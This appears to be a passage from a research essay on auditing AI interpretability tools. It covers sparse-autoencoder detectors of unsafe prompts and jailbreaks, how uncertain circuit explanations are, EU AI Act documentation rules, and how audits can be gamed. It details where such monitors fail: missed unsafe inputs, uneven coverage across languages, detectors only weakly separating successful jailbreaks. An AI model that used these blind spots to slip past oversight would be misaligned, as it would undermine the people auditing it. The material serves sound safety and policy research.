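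This is good evidence that an SAE can flag very unusual text with few false alarms, but the test doesn't show how much the error and the latents each contributed. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the error alone. One of the paper's detectors sorts safe prompts into clusters, adjusts an SAE to reconstruct each cluster from a limited set of latents, and scores new prompts by the length of the error. Its training uses no unsafe prompts.

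On six models, this detector distinguished unsafe from safe inputs with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.92. A much simpler method got 0.76 to 0.91 by measuring how far an activation was from the average safe one, adjusted for how much safe activations vary in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The error-based detector did better on five of the six models, but by at most 0.004 on three of those. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe is the better choice for an auditor who already knows what to look for.

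A detector with an AUROC near 0.9 also misses many unsafe inputs when its false alarm rate is kept tolerable. If the scores of safe and unsafe inputs followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 that wrongly flagged 5% of safe inputs would catch only 57% of unsafe ones.

Other detectors use an SAE's latents but not its error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) compared the latents active on an image with the average for its predicted class. On a vision transformer, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, this method missed an average of 26.4% of images from eight unfamiliar datasets, ranging from 3.5% on handwritten digits to 83.8% on the hardest dataset. The layer that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images also varied between datasets, so a detector at one layer may miss images that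 a detector at another would catch.

Johnston and colleagues got equally uneven results. Their best detectors separated normal from faulty-rule cases almost perfectly on arithmetic. But the average detector for Llama did no better than chance on questions about city populations and the sentiment of a text, even though the model had learned to behave differently in normal and faulty-rule cases.

Jailbreaks are a harder test than typos, because the text of a successful one can look much like that of a failed one. Suresh and colleagues used the number of extra active latents to tell successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B from failed ones, and were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

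Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high for rare problems. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts are truly unusual, and a flag catches all of them but also 2.3% of the rest. The auditor would have about 23,100 flagged transcripts, of which one in 231 is truly unusual. The flag may still be worthwhile because it cuts the number of transcripts to examine by 98%, but the next method has to be practical to run on those that remain.

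Uneven coverage creates another problem for this kind of flag. Suppose the error averages 1.0 on English tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 2.0 on Russian tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A threshold of 1.5 would flag 89% of Russian tokens and 0.6% of English ones, so the flag would mostly detect Russian. Auditors should compare each token's error with the usual error for its region. They could also use the regression of Engels and colleagues, which predicts the error from the activation, and flag tokens whose actual error is much higher than predicted.

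The best dictionary for flagging may also be a poor one for explaining. Chen and colleagues want an SAE that reconstructs safe prompts well and everything else badly, but explanation requires one that reconstructs as much as possible, so an auditor might keep two. Low reconstruction error never shows that a token is harmless, because a dictionary with latents for the relevant concepts can reconstruct harmful content well.

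### When defensible choices change the explanation

Besides knowing what a tool leaves out, an auditor needs to know whether another competent person would get the same explanation from it. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this for circuits, sets of connections inside a model that are meant to account for a particular behaviour.

The study used GPT-2 small and a standard task in which the model must work out who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Researchers make many choices when they look for a circuit, such as how to switch off a connection, how to measure the effect, and how many connections to keep. Mahale took options for seven such choices from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company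 might file with a regulator, about where the behaviour happens and how widely it is spread.

Two numbers summarise how well the statements agree. If *n* of the *N* combinations lead to a given statement, then

flip rate = 1 − (sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all statements) ÷ (*N*(*N* − 1))

modal share = largest *n* ÷ *N*

The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements. If six of ten analysts attribute a behaviour to early layers and four to late layers, the flip rate is 53% and the modal share is 60%.

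In the real results, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, with a modal share of 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, with 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. Knowing which examples one circuit got right also gave almost no information about which ones another would get right, so the circuits weren't different routes to the same behaviour.

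Agreeing on a standard method would only partly resolve the disagreement. Fixing the measure of effect, the most influential choice, reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and described location only as early, middle or late layers, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about location, but two analysts would still contradict each other more than a quarter of the time.

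Mahale proposes that a company may file an explanation only if

modal share ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. At α = 0.20, the most generous level in the study, 80% of the defensible combinations would have to give the same statement. The circuit explanations fail easily. Even the simplest statement for a person affected by a decision, with only two possible versions, had a modal share of 73%.

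The rule is useful because a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is right. But several methods could agree because they all miss the same thing, and a vague statement such as "the model uses several layers" would always pass. A company could also leave out the combinations that disagree, although Mahale's protocol makes this harder by requiring the company to publish the full list with a citation for each option. The evidence comes from one small model and one task, and Mahale doesn't claim that the percentages apply to larger models.

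Auditors could apply the same rule to claims about coverage. Suppose they rank the regions under 20 defensible combinations of dictionary, measure and token positions, and Russian chat comes last in 17. The modal share is 85%, so the claim that Russian chat is the worst-covered region passes at α = 0.20 but fails at α = 0.10.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation, and Annex IV lists what it must contain. As Mahale quotes it, point 2(b) covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and point 2(e) covers an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. Neither point mentions coverage or requires providers to state which inputs or people their explanations are least reliable for.

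The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept Annex IV as the minimum. Small and medium-sized companies could already provide the information in a simplified form, and the amendments extended this option to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps. They also postponed the documentation duty until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, under Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product laws in Annex I.

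Article 86, in the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most kinds of Annex III system. It applies when an organisation makes a decision based on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

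Article 86 doesn't mention uneven coverage either, but it gives each affected person a right to an explanation, so good average coverage wouldn't help someone if nobody can explain the decision about them. It is less clear how much the right would help that person in practice. The Article sets no standard for the quality of an explanation, and an organisation might be able to describe the system's role and the main elements of a decision without looking inside the model.

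Two of the 2026 changes could indirectly reveal coverage gaps. When another company takes over legal responsibility for a high-risk system, for example after changing it substantially, the original provider must generally tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". A provider that knows its explanations fail for some inputs might have to disclose this, though the phrase could cover only failures of the system itself. The EU's AI Office can also order the companies it supervises to give it access to their systems and explain them. It could use that power to request results by region, but these provisions don't require it to.

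### Cost and gaming

One objection to reporting coverage by region is that it takes too much work. An earlier example divided text by token position, frequency and type into 150 combinations, so planting 20 cases in each would require 3,000. If companies had to publish the scores, they would also have an incentive to improve the scores instead of the explanations. This worry is reasonable, since work cited by Mahale shows that researchers can raise two common measures of explanation quality without changing the model's predictions or the explanations.

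Some parts of the report take much more work than others. Breaking down reconstruction error by region takes almost no extra work, because researchers already calculate the error for every token before averaging it and only need to label the tokens. Planted cases take a lot of work, but an auditor needs them only for regions that matter to the question. An audit of a medical chatbot for English and Spanish speakers might need four regions and 80 cases. Checking whether a result holds under other analytic choices can also take little work, at least once someone has run the analyses. Mahale describes the calculation as little work compared with the search for the circuits.

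Gaming is a more serious problem, but a single average is even easier to game than a set of regional scores. A company can raise its average by improving only the text that is already well explained, or merge a bad region into a large good one. Regions that an outside auditor chooses in advance make both tricks harder. Recall on planted cases is also harder to fake than FVU, provided the company doesn't know what the auditor planted. A company that knows the cases can train the tool on them, which would help the tool much as the incriminating documents helped the SAE in Anthropic's audit game. Auditors would therefore have to keep their cases secret and replace them regularly, which adds to the cost.
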